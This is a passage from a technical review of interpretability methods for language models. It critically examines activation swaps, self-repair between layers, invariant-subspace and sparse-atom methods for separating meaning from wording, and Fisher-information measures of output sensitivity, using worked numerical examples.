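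Swaps in early and late layers had very different effects, but the size of the change does not explain why. On a separate set of sentences, Scott and colleagues measured the cosine distance (based on the angle between two vectors) between a word's states in its two contexts. In Llama, the median distance was 0.48 in the early layers, 0.55 in the middle and 0.48 in the late layers. A likely reason for the different effects is that, after an early swap, later attention still draws on "steep" or "local" in the base sentence, which restores the original meaning.

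The swap effectiveness ratio is harder to defend. The paper's text describes its denominator as the divergence between the two unaltered contexts, which would be constant for each pair. The formula instead uses the distance that remains between the altered output and the donor's. This distance approaches zero as the swap succeeds, so the ratio grows without limit. In the three-token example from the discussion of metrics, the base gives probabilities of (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and the donor (0.15, 0.70, 0.15):

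| Output after the swap | Swap effectiveness | R (share of the distance to the donor removed) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.425, 0.425, 0.15) | 1 | 0.77 |
| (0.17, 0.68, 0.15) | about 500 | 0.998 |
| (0.16, 0.69, 0.15) | about 2,050 | 0.9995 |
| (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) | infinite | 1 |

Moving one percentage point of probability from the first token to the second quadruples the ratio. A ratio above 1 shows that the output is closer to the donor's than to the base's by this measure. But the ratio's rise in GPT-2 from 22–25 in the middle layers to about 1,000 in the late ones does not mean that the late states have forty times as much influence. The researchers plot averages on a logarithmic scale, which limits the weight of extreme values but does not remove their cause. The token overlaps describe the same results better.

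### Later components that oppose the change

A layer can also respond to a change by counteracting it. Researchers first studied this as self-repair, in which removing an apparently important component has less effect than expected because later components compensate.

McGrath and colleagues studied how later layers respond to a replaced component in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. On 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward blocks, which ordinarily lower the logit of the favoured token, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about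 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, the random disabling of units during training, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing such redundancy.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If replacing a head's output removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost contribution, so replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

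Normalisation is one reason the model partly compensates for a replaced head. Replacing a head's output tends to shorten the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the correct token has a logit of 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

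They also traced part of the effect to a few neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In the first-order formula, this response is Jδ = −0.7δ, and it doesn't require the network to detect any damage.

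Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that this kind of standing opposition is the explanation. Four models judged whether statements were true, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of doses λ, where λ = 1 is the neuron's ordinary value, λ = −1 is its value on the partner statement (a full swap), and λ = 0 is the midpoint. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

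contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, which the paper calls counterweights. As the main neurons' signal weakens, a counterweight's contribution becomes more favourable to the original verdict.

The shape of the response helps distinguish this from a backup that switches on after damage, which would stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough and then jump. The researchers fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1. These lines predicted the results at ½ and −½, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond a full swap.

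Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the audited compensation. The earlier 30% figure concerned whole attention heads on varied text and used a different denominator, so the two results do not directly conflict. The claim of a single explanation goes further than the evidence, because the main experiments covered one task with a one-word answer, and the later directions came from a list of directions whose output vocabulary concerned truth or falsehood. In a further test on GPT-2's indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

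Layers also oppose each other when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers scaled one layer's vector between zero and double its normal size, the next layer's opposition changed almost linearly.

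They then averaged the next layer's Jacobian, J, with its transpose and used the resulting matrix to find which directions the layer reversed. Along an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue e, a small change δ becomes (1 + e)δ after the layer, so the layer cancels the change if e is −1 and enlarges it by half if e is 0.5. The researchers looked at the fifty directions along which the previous layer had written most strongly, which accounted for at least 15% of the variance of its contribution. The eigenvalues for these directions clustered around −1 and 0.5 when the layers opposed each other, and around zero when they did not.

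The next layer could therefore almost undo a swap along a direction with an eigenvalue near −1. The component could still matter, because the eigenvalue describes only the response along that same direction, and the layer may also have written related information in other directions. The researchers did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so the many swap experiments on that model may poorly predict how quickly newer models counteract a change.

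Compensation can also help researchers find components that ordinary patching misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main components for a task and then tests which previously weak ones have become important.

### Dependence on context and size

Even when nothing downstream counteracts a swap, its effect depends on the rest of the state. Suppose the output is m × b, where m is the swapped component and b is everything else. The base has m = 1 and b = 1, and the donor has m = 3 and b = 5. Copying the donor's m into the base raises the output from 1 to 3, a change of 2. Copying the base's m into the donor lowers the output from 15 to 5, a change of 10. Both experiments exchange the same two values of m, but they give very different estimates of its importance.

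In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the gap between the two estimates (8 here) an interaction effect. They prove that the gap is zero if the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range. Otherwise, its upper bound grows with the sizes of the changes in the component and in the rest, and with the curvature of the later computation. They studied attention heads, for which "the rest" is whatever bypasses the head. In a subspace swap, the rest includes the subspace's complement.

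They ranked attention heads by importance, once with each direction of patching. On a grammar task whose paired inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium, where the paired inputs were less similar, the correlation was as low as 0.15. Interaction also hid the backup heads in GPT-2 small, whose importance appears only when other heads are disabled. Effects were also not additive across heads. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than replacing only the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the task's circuit.

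The size of a change matters for a similar reason. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) altered single coordinates of attention-head outputs in Llama 3.2 3B, on a task that asks for the French translation of an English word. They chose coordinates from the 16 that a first-order estimate ranked as most helpful, and varied how much they added to each. The correct token's logit did not change in proportion to the amount added, and for some of these coordinates it fell. When they altered two coordinates in different layers together, adding a different amount to each gave the best result.

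This result is compatible with the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found. Their law describes one later direction's contribution within the range between two real inputs, whereas Ernst and colleagues measured the output logit, which combines every route. Varying the size of the change also shows how the effect depends on size, which a single swap cannot show. A swap moves the component by the distance between the base and the donor, which differs from pair to pair, so an average effect over many pairs combines different points on a curve. If the curve bends or reverses, the average may describe few of the pairs well.

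## Swapping the part of a state that survives paraphrase

Most of the experiments so far replaced whole states or whole components, which requires no choice of direction. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Agnibh Dasgupta, Abdullah All Tanvir and Xin Zhong choose a subspace by finding directions along which the hidden state barely moves when a sentence is reworded but moves a lot when its meaning changes. They then swap the component along those directions, and separately the component outside them, and measure the effect on the output. The search doesn't use the output, so swapping the chosen component won't necessarily change it.

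### Rewordings and edits of one sentence

The dataset has 57,400 sentences from 13 domains, divided into 1,400 groups. Each group has a base sentence, 20 variants that preserve its meaning and 20 that change it. For the base sentence "What is the official language of France?", one variant that preserves the meaning is "Which language holds official status in France?". Half of the variants that change the meaning stay close to the topic ("What is the national currency of France?"), and the other half change the topic ("What is the longest river in South America?").

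The researchers found each subspace using ten rewordings and ten changes of meaning, which were half of the variants of each kind, and kept the other half for the swaps. They repeated the search for every group and layer in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. The method therefore produces many local subspaces, each fitted around one sentence, rather than a single subspace for meaning in general.

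The search starts from the hidden state z at the last token. For each variant, the displacement is d = z(variant) − z(base). Two matrices summarise the displacements:

S_preserve = (1/10) Σ d dᵀ, summed over the ten rewordings

S_change = (1/10) Σ d dᵀ, summed over the ten changes of meaning

For a unit vector v, vᵀ d dᵀ v equals (v·d)², so vᵀ S v is the average squared distance that the variants move the state along v. The researchers call these matrices covariances, although a covariance strictly requires subtracting the average displacement first. They skip that step, so a shift that all ten variants share also counts as variation.

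### From two matrices to a projection

A good direction has a large vᵀ S_change v and a small vᵀ S_preserve v, so the method maximises their ratio:

λ(v) = vᵀ S_change v / vᵀ (S_preserve + εI) v

The small positive number ε (the researchers suggest 0.0001) prevents division by zero, because ten rewordings leave most directions with no variation at all. At a maximum, the gradient of the ratio is zero. That gradient is proportional to S_change v − λ(S_preserve + εI)v, so the best directions satisfy

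S_change v = λ (S_preserve + εI) v

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, whereas an ordinary one would have only λv on the right. Each solution v has a value λ, the ratio of the two kinds of variation along v. The researchers keep the k solutions with the largest λ, usually with k = 32.

This calculation is equivalent to stretching and squeezing the space until rewording moves the state equally far in every direction, then finding the directions in which changes of meaning move it furthest.

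The solutions are usually not perpendicular, so adding up the projections onto them would count their overlap twice. With the directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0)/√2, for example, this sum would turn the vector (1, 0, 0) into (1.5, 0.5, 0). A projection should leave this vector unchanged, because it already lies in the subspace. QR decomposition replaces the k directions with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. With these as the columns of a matrix U, the projection is P = UUᵀ. The invariant component of a state h is Ph, and the nuisance component is h − Ph.

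### How the choice differs from PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. Contrastive PCA first subtracts the covariance of a second dataset, multiplied by a weight α that the researcher chooses. Here it would select the leading eigenvectors of S_change − α S_preserve.

Suppose the state has two coordinates, with variances of 9 and 4 under changes of meaning and 9 and 1 under rewording:

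S_change = diag(9, 4), S_preserve = diag(9, 1)

| Method | Score of axis 1 | Score of axis 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on S_change | 9 | 4 | Axis 1 |
| Contrastive PCA, α = 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Axis 1 |
| Contrastive PCA, α = 1 | 0 | 3 | Axis 2 |
| Eigenvalue ratio, ε near 0 | 1 | 4 | Axis 2 |

PCA picks axis 1, although rewording moves the state along it just as far as a change of meaning does. The eigenvalue ratio picks axis 2. Contrastive PCA picks axis 1 when α is below 0.625, where 9 − 9α equals 4 − α, and axis 2 when α is above it. The ratio method doesn't use α, but ε can have a similar effect, since the ratio would also favour axis 1 if ε were above 5.4.

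A very small ε causes a different problem. Suppose a third axis has a variance of only 0.01 under changes of meaning and exactly zero under the ten rewordings. With ε = 0.0001, its ratio is 100, compared with 4 for axis 2. The method would rank this axis above axis 2, even though changes of meaning barely move the state along it, because none of the ten rewordings happened to move the state in that direction.

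This is normal for a real model. Most of the nine models have hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, and ten rewordings can move the state along at most ten independent directions, so at least 4,086 directions have no observed variation. If ε is small enough, the method therefore amounts to removing everything along the ten rewording displacements and then applying PCA to what is left of the meaning changes. "Invariant" then means unaffected by these ten rewordings, and testing whether the stability extends further requires new ones.

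### Results of the swaps

The researchers swapped one component of the last token's state at a time, in the four layers with the largest leading eigenvalues. The replacements came from variants they had not used to find the subspace, or from sentences in a different group. The table gives the ranges of KL(base ‖ after) and the mean squared error of the logits across the nine models.

| Component replaced | Donor | KL | Squared error |
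|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Rewording | 0.034–0.052 | 0.386–0.523 |
| Invariant | Changed meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 | 0.918–1.184 |
| Invariant | Different group | 0.974–0.991 | 0.962–0.982 |
| Nuisance | Rewording | 0.118–0.149 | 0.541–0.691 |
| Nuisance | Changed meaning, same group | 0.109–0.138 | 0.594–0.741 |
| Nuisance | Different group | 0.014–0.105 | 0.003–0.061 |

The within-group results for the invariant component match the hypothesis. A donor with a changed meaning moved the output eight to ten times as far, measured by KL divergence, as a reworded donor did. The rewordings were new, so the low values in the first row also suggest that the component is stable beyond the ten rewordings used to find it.

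The pattern also appeared on 200 additional examples that require combining two facts. One example gives "Maya lives in Brookfield. Brookfield is in Canada." and asks for Maya's country. Its altered version moves Brookfield to France. At layers 3 to 5, replacing the invariant component produced an average KL of 0.35–0.39, compared with 0.06–0.08 for the nuisance component.

Swapping the nuisance component also changed the output. Rewordings had a slightly larger effect than changed meanings when measured by KL, and a slightly smaller one when measured by squared error. An effect from rewordings makes sense if the component holds wording, though it would be a problem if the component were supposed to have no influence. Rewordings often change the whole form of a sentence, while edits that change the meaning but stay on topic preserve it, so the reworded donor often differs more from the base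 in wording. For "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats", one rewording is "Detail how house cats pursue and capture prey", whereas one edit only replaces "hunting" with "sleeping".

### Depth and leakage

The researchers also swapped each component at every layer. When they swapped the invariant component, KL rose with depth for donors with a changed meaning but stayed near zero for rewordings. The gap was widest in the middle and late layers. The smallest model, Phi-4-mini, responded slightly more to rewordings in its early and middle layers. When they swapped the nuisance component, KL rose for both kinds of donor, with no consistent gap between them.

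The informative part is the gap between the curves. Almost any swap at the last position should become more effective with depth, so the rise itself is not evidence that meaning emerges late.

Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with these curves. The researchers list the average KL for swaps of the invariant component at layers 3, 5 and 8 without stating which donors they used. In six of the nine models, the average is lower at layer 8 than at layer 3. For Mistral-7B, the average at layer 3 is 0.183, but a separate comparison at the same layer gives 0.0018 for donors with a changed meaning. The lower figure is more plausible for an early swap at the last position.

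The researchers attribute the effect of the nuisance swaps to leakage, in which some semantic information remains in the nuisance component. They think this leakage comes from the small number of variants, flaws in those variants, and the curvature of the region where the states lie. They conclude that the method separates the dominant directions of meaning from the rest but does not fully separate meaning from wording.

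Leakage can also occur without any of these causes. Suppose rewording moves a two-coordinate state along (1, 1)/√2, and a change of meaning moves it along (1, 0). The direction with the highest ratio is (1, −1)/√2, because rewording has no effect on it. But half of the squared length of the meaning change lies in the complement, which is the nuisance component, so swapping that component also copies part of the meaning change. Complete separation is possible only if meaning and wording move the state at right angles to each other, and training does not require this.

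### What the choice of directions already implies

The eight- to tenfold difference in KL is the main evidence that the invariant component carries meaning, but the selection method makes some difference likely. The method selects directions along which changes of meaning move the state much further than rewordings do. Swapping in the component from a donor with a different meaning therefore changes the state more than swapping it in from a paraphrase, and larger changes usually have larger effects.

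In the two-axis example, the average squared change along axis 2 is 4 for a changed meaning and 1 for a rewording. For small changes, KL is proportional to the square of the change, so the two average KLs are 4c and c, where c is the output's sensitivity to axis 2. Their ratio is 4 whatever the value of c, even if the model hardly uses the axis.

A large ratio therefore shows that the new variants move the state in much the same pattern as the ones used in the search, and that the output depends on the component at least a little. To show that the output is especially sensitive to these directions, the researchers would still need to compare them with other directions, using changes of the same size.

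The researchers did not include such a control, or even swap a random subspace. A random one would be easy to beat, since 32 random directions out of 4,096 contain on average 0.8% of a displacement's squared length. A PCA subspace would be a harder test, because it contains much of the displacement but isn't chosen to separate rewording from changed meaning. They compared their method with PCA and contrastive PCA when measuring geometry and identifying models, but not in the swaps.

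The nuisance swaps serve as a partial control. When both kinds of swap used donors with a changed meaning, swapping the nuisance component had about a third of the effect of swapping the invariant component, even though the nuisance component spans nearly all of the state's dimensions. If most of the displacement lay in the nuisance component, this would be strong evidence that the output is unusually sensitive to the invariant directions. But the researchers do not report how the displacements within a group divide between the two components.

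A sentence from a group on another topic usually differs from the base in wording as well as meaning, so swapping in its nuisance component should change the output at least as much as swapping in a paraphrase's. In every model it changed the output less. This may be because only 1–2% of the squared distance between two groups' average states lay in the nuisance component. If individual sentences behave like these averages, swapping the nuisance component between groups changes the state very little, while swapping the invariant component replaces nearly everything that differs. The KL of about 0.98 would then be close to the effect of swapping the whole state, and would be weak evidence that the subspace isolates meaning.

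This explanation leaves unclear how edits of one sentence could yield a subspace that contains 98% of the distance to an unrelated topic. PCA chooses directions that capture as much variance as possible, yet the same number of PCA directions left out roughly 30–70% of that distance. Averaging also cancels much of the wording particular to individual sentences, so a typical pair of sentences should differ more in the nuisance component than the averages do.

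The between-group values may not be on the same scale as the others. KL and squared error have different units, and neither has an upper limit of 1. Yet for the invariant component, both lie between 0.96 and 0.99 in all nine models and all three groups listed. Dividing each effect by that of a whole-state swap could have produced such values, but the researchers describe no such step. By squared error, seven of the nine models even responded more to a changed meaning within the group than to a change of topic. Comparisons among the within-group values are therefore safer evidence than comparisons of within-group with between-group values.

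### Ten edits cannot define thirty-two directions

The researchers repeated the swaps with subspaces of k = 1, 10 and 32 dimensions and obtained nearly the same curves. They concluded that a few leading directions hold most of the invariant structure, which is a property of the representation and not a result of tuning k.

Part of this result follows from the sample size. S_change is a sum of ten rank-one matrices d dᵀ, so its rank is at most ten, and at most ten directions can have λ above zero. If k is 32, the remaining 22 directions have λ = 0, which means none of the ten edits moved the state along them. Thousands of directions meet that condition, and the choice of 22 among them is arbitrary. Those 22 would contain about 0.5% of the squared length of a typical new displacement, so adding them should make little difference.

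The researchers also plot 32 eigenvalues for each layer on a logarithmic scale, which cannot show zeros. Either the values after the tenth are rounding errors, or the researchers used more variants for the plot than the split they describe allows.

The comparison between 1 and 10 dimensions is meaningful and suggests that one direction accounts for most of the effect. This might be because half of the edits change the base sentence's topic. If those edits share a common shift, the leading direction will tend to follow it, since the method does not subtract the average displacement. Such a direction could encode that the sentence is no longer about France without encoding the new topic. KL from the base cannot distinguish this direction from one that also encodes the new topic, but swaps with a specific predicted answer could.

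### Later tests of the same method

Tanvir and Zhong (2026), two of the three people who introduced the covariance method, used it in *Fisher-IRG* as a baseline for a new method that takes the output's sensitivity into account. They also compared it with random subspaces, but in a search task rather than in swaps. They took 1,800 base sentences, each with one new rewording and five new changes of meaning. They projected all the states onto a 16-dimensional subspace and checked whether the rewording was the closest of the six to the base sentence.

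| States compared | Rewording ranked first |
|---|---|
| Full state | 87.3% |
| Contrastive PCA subspace | 84.1% |
| PCA subspace | 82.9% |
| Random subspace | 80.3% |
| Covariance-based invariant subspace | 79.1% |

On average across seven models, a subspace designed to ignore rewording was therefore slightly worse than a random subspace at recognising a rewording. This test differs from a swap, and it used states averaged over all tokens instead of the last token's state. Random projections also preserve distances fairly well, so they are a stronger baseline here than they would be in a swap. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that these directions capture a sentence's meaning and little else.

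Tanvir and Zhong also estimated the subspaces repeatedly from different samples of each group's variants. For 16 dimensions, their distances correspond to a typical angle of 34 to 46 degrees between two covariance-based subspaces for the same sentence. The angle would be 0 degrees for identical subspaces and close to 90 for unrelated ones in so large a space. The estimates are therefore partly repeatable, but the exact subspace depends considerably on which variants the researcher uses.

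The original paper also used the invariant components to identify which model had produced a set of hidden states. Accuracy averaged 95% on four unmodified models, compared with 89% for contrastive PCA and 86% for PCA. This result is weak evidence about meaning, because Ahtesham and Zhong later found that random projections could distinguish the original, fine-tuned and distilled versions of a model about as well as directions learned from changes of meaning.

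### Sparse directions shared by all sentences

A subspace has no preferred axes. Rotating the columns of U within it leaves P, and therefore every swap, unchanged. Ahtesham and Zhong's *Invariant Atoms* proposes a more specific structure, in which changes of meaning follow particular directions, called atoms, and each change uses only a few of them. The researchers trained 256 atoms per model and shared them across all sentences, instead of finding a new subspace for each group. Their dataset again has 1,400 groups, but with 64,093 sentences, eight styles of rewording and seven types of edit, such as negating a statement or replacing an entity.

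For each displacement d, an encoder computes 256 coefficients as Wd + b. It keeps the 32 with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix A and α is the list of coefficients, then Aα is the reconstructed displacement. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the reconstruction error for changes of meaning, ‖d_change − Aα‖²
- the atoms' response to rewording, ‖Aᵀd_preserve‖²
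- the overlap between atoms, ‖AᵀA − I‖²

The published objective includes the second quantity twice, under different names and with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, which is equivalent to a single penalty with a weight of 0.8.

Training can reduce this penalty without finding better directions. Halving the length of every atom and doubling every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but quarters the response to rewording. The third term pushes the atoms towards a length of one, which discourages this rescaling but does not prevent it. In the Qwen model, the average response to formal rewordings was 8 for the learned atoms and 2,257 for PCA directions. The researchers acknowledge that the atoms' lengths affect such comparisons.

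Their main measure, selectivity, avoids most of this problem. It divides the atoms' squared response to each change of meaning by their average squared response to rewordings of the same sentence, so shortening all the atoms equally doesn't change the selectivity. A value above 1 means the atoms respond more to meaning than to wording.

| Directions | Selectivity | Relative reconstruction error |
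|---|---|---|
| Learned with the full objective | 1.05–2.05 | 0.68–0.77 |
| Learned from reconstruction only | 0.58–1.02 | 0.65–0.76 |
| PCA | 0.58–0.93 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Random | 0.57–0.86 | 0.97–0.99 |

The values for random directions are below 1 in all seven models, so in this dataset rewording tended to move the state further than a change of meaning did. This fits the earlier explanation of why nuisance components from reworded donors had an effect, which was the slightly larger of the two effects when measured by KL.

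The second row is the researchers' comparison with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild hidden states from a small number of active features. Many interpretability researchers use them to find meaningful directions. Training on reconstruction alone reduced the error slightly but lowered selectivity in every model, for example from 1.27 to 0.69 in Mistral. Removing one of the duplicated penalties had little effect, but removing both also gave 0.69.

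The comparison shows that accurate reconstruction does not by itself produce directions that ignore wording. It is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders as normally used, which reconstruct whole states rather than differences between states. They also usually have more features than the state has dimensions, often many more, while the comparison used only 256 features, far fewer than the number of dimensions. The full objective directly penalises the response to rewording, which is the denominator of the selectivity measure, so some advantage on that measure was to be expected.

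Selectivity also varied greatly by type of edit. In the six models with detailed results, it was 1.69–4.82 for negation but only 0.49–0.68 for replaced entities. The atoms' squared response was therefore about 1.5 to 2 times as large for rewording as for a new entity, although replacing an entity is one of the most common edits in swap experiments. On groups withheld entirely from training, overall selectivity ranged from 0.96 to 1.76, so the directions partly carried over to new sentences.

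### Injecting and deleting atoms

To test whether the atoms affect the output, Ahtesham and Zhong paired base sentences with versions whose meaning had been changed. Injection adds Aα to the base sentence's state, which should move the output towards the changed sentence's output. Deletion subtracts Aα from the changed sentence's state, which should move the output back towards the base sentence's output.

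Injection is closely related to a subspace swap. If the atoms were perpendicular and of length one, and the encoder computed the coefficients as Aᵀd and kept all of them, the new state would be

h_base + AAᵀ(h_donor − h_base)

This is the swap formula with P = AAᵀ. Keeping only the 32 largest coefficients means that the subspace differs from pair to pair.

The researchers measured R, the share of the initial KL from the target that the intervention removes. Across the seven models, the median R ranged from 0.07 to 0.29 for deletion and from 0.08 to 0.28 for injection. In DeepSeek, the median for deletion rose from 0.03 with only the strongest atom to 0.29 with all 32. Changes of equal length along other atoms had almost no effect. A second control, which kept the selected atoms but shuffled their coefficients and flipped signs, had medians between −0.013 and 0.008.

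The shuffled control shows that the right directions must also be combined in the right amounts. But both controls move the state in ways mostly unrelated to the difference between the two inputs, whereas Aα approximates that difference and accounts for roughly half of its squared length. Moving a state a good part of the way towards the donor's state should bring the output closer to the donor's, whichever directions the researcher uses to describe the move.

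PCA directions would test this, because they reconstruct the difference almost as accurately as the atoms but are less selective for meaning. If injecting the PCA reconstruction gave a similar R, the atoms would be a convenient description of the change and not a special part of the model's computation. The researchers did not report this comparison. They also gave no result for a whole-state swap, so it is hard to judge whether 0.07–0.29 is a large share of what is possible. They intervened at the last position in layers 12 to 20, and attention in later layers can still gather information about the original sentence from earlier positions.

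The claim that the atoms are preferred directions also depends on whether repeated training produces the same ones. The researchers trained each model's atoms five times with different random seeds and matched the most similar atoms between every two runs. The matched pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.66–0.77, and between 24% and 47% of them exceeded 0.9. The trained atoms had a similarity of only 0.29–0.34 to their starting directions, so training had moved them well away from those directions.

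However, all five runs started from the same PCA directions, so the agreement may partly reflect that shared start. The researchers therefore do not claim that the atoms are unique. The subspaces that the atoms span agreed more closely across runs, with an average similarity of 0.81–0.89. Swapping the whole subspace depends only on the span, so this is the relevant figure for such a swap. An intervention that uses one or a few atoms depends on the individual directions, more than half of which did not closely recur.

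## Two swaps of output-sensitive directions with opposite results

The covariance method in *Invariant Features* chooses directions by how far the hidden state moves along them, regardless of whether the output depends on them. Two other studies from 2026 looked for directions along which a small change in the state has a large effect on the output, and swapped the state's component along those directions. These swaps changed the output more than swapping the rest of the state in one study, but had almost no effect in the other.

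### Sensitivity to a small change

Both studies measure sensitivity with the Fisher information. For each possible next token y, let g_y be the gradient of its log probability with respect to the hidden state h. This vector points in the direction that raises the log probability of y fastest. The Fisher information is the average of g_y g_yᵀ, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

F = Σ p(y) g_y g_yᵀ

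A Taylor expansion links this matrix to KL divergence. If the state changes by a small vector δ, log p(y) changes by approximately g_y·δ + ½ δᵀH_y δ, where H_y is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(y). KL(base ‖ after) is the average fall in log probability, so

KL ≈ −Σ p(y) g_y·δ − ½ Σ p(y) δᵀH_y δ

The first sum is zero, because each p(y) g_y is the gradient of p(y), and the probabilities always add up to 1. Differentiating Σ p(y) g_y = 0 once more gives Σ p(y)(g_y g_yᵀ + H_y) = 0, so the average of −H_y equals F. This leaves

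KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ½ Σ p(y) (g_y·δ)²

For small changes, KL is therefore half the average squared change in log probability.

Suppose a state has two coordinates and the model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 to three possible next tokens, A, B and C. Moving one unit along axis 1 raises B's logit by 1 and lowers C's by 1. Moving one unit along axis 2 raises A's logit by 0.1. The Fisher information is then diag(0.30, 0.0021), so the output is about 140 times as sensitive to axis 1 as to axis 2.

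| Change δ | ½ δᵀFδ | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| (0, 2) | 0.0042 | 0.0041 |
| (0, 20) | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The change (0, 2) is ten times as long as (0.2, 0) but has a smaller effect. For (0, 20), the formula's result is already 40% too high.

### Long moves with small effects

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, write the Fisher information as a product that shows where an effect can be lost:

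F = JᵀCJ

Here J is the Jacobian of all the remaining layers, which turns a small change in h into a change in the final hidden state. C is the covariance of the output matrix's rows (one row per token), weighted by the current probabilities. A large change in h has little effect if the remaining layers shrink it, or if it shifts the logits of all the plausible tokens by about the same amount. Such a shared shift barely changes the softmax probabilities. If one token has almost all the probability, C is close to zero and no small change in h has much effect.

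In real models, sensitivity is very uneven across directions. Wang and colleagues computed F exactly at four layers of GPT-2 Small and found that its eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective rank measures how many directions hold most of the sensitivity. Its median was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer.

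They use this unevenness for steering, which means adding a vector to the state to change one aspect of the output. Let q be the gradient of a score for the desired concept. For a given increase in the score, moving along F⁻¹q instead of q minimizes ½ δᵀFδ. In the example above, suppose the score rises by 1 per unit along either axis. Moving by (0.5, 0.5) raises the score by 1 and changes the output by 0.038 nats of KL, while moving by (0.007, 0.993) raises it equally but changes the output by only 0.001 nats.

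On three changes of verb form in GPT-2 Small, such as "run" to "runs", the method caused less KL among unrelated tokens than five existing methods, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5. Replacing F with the identity matrix raised that KL by a factor of only 1.3, so much of the advantage over the weaker methods came from other parts of the procedure. The same comparison gave factors of 1.8 and 2.5 in the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, and no significant difference in the deepest layers tested.

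Tanvir and Zhong tested how distance relates to effect on their own sentences. For each base sentence and layer, they looked for a rewording and a change of meaning that moved the state by distances within 10% of each other. They counted how often the change of meaning altered the output at least twice as much as the rewording did, measured by KL divergence.

| Model | Share of matched pairs | Layers with any such pair |
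|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 24.1% | 32 of 32 |
| Gemma | 17.1% | 28 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.6% | 27 of 28 |
| LLaMA-3 | 5.8% | 22 of 32 |

The share also varied within a model. In Mistral it was 52% at layer 17 and 0.5% at layer 31. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine the effect on the output. But most matched pairs showed no such gap, and the researchers did not count the opposite cases, in which the rewording had at least twice the effect. Without that count, we can't tell from the table how closely differences in effect correspond to differences in meaning.

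### Where the approximation fails

The formula describes small changes, but a full swap is often large. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% on the base input and a swap raises its logit by 8, which brings its probability to about 75%. The formula predicts a KL of 0.03, but the exact value is 1.37. The error arises because F weights each token by its probability before the swap. This happens even if every logit is a linear function of the state.

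The layers in between can add to the error. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved the state after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output stayed nearly constant at first, then changed sharply, usually at a single boundary. Untrained models did not have these stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. The Fisher information at the starting point describes only the flat part of such a path, so it could be close to zero for a swap that changes the answer.

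This robustness also depends on direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated hidden states towards various directions without changing the states' length, and measured the smallest angle at which the response in a later layer exceeded a threshold. This angle varied by direction.

Some of the flat stretch may come from KL itself. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), KL rises like a step even when the change is made just before the output matrix, where no remaining layers can correct it. KL follows this pattern for the unlikely token above. It is only 0.05 halfway through the swap, when the token's logit has risen by 4, then 0.33 after three quarters of the swap and 1.37 at the end.

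Both swap studies choose directions by how sensitive the output is to small changes along them, but test those directions with full swaps. Their results therefore depend on how far apart the two inputs lie along the chosen directions and how the network responds between them, neither of which the selection measures.

### Contrasting two kinds of neighbourhood

Tanvir and Zhong's method, Fisher-IRG, keeps the structure of the covariance method but replaces both of its matrices. It computes the Fisher information at the hidden state of each variant of a sentence. F_preserve is the average over the rewordings, and F_change is the average over the variants with a changed meaning. The method then finds the directions with the largest ratio

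vᵀ F_change v / vᵀ (F_preserve + εI) v

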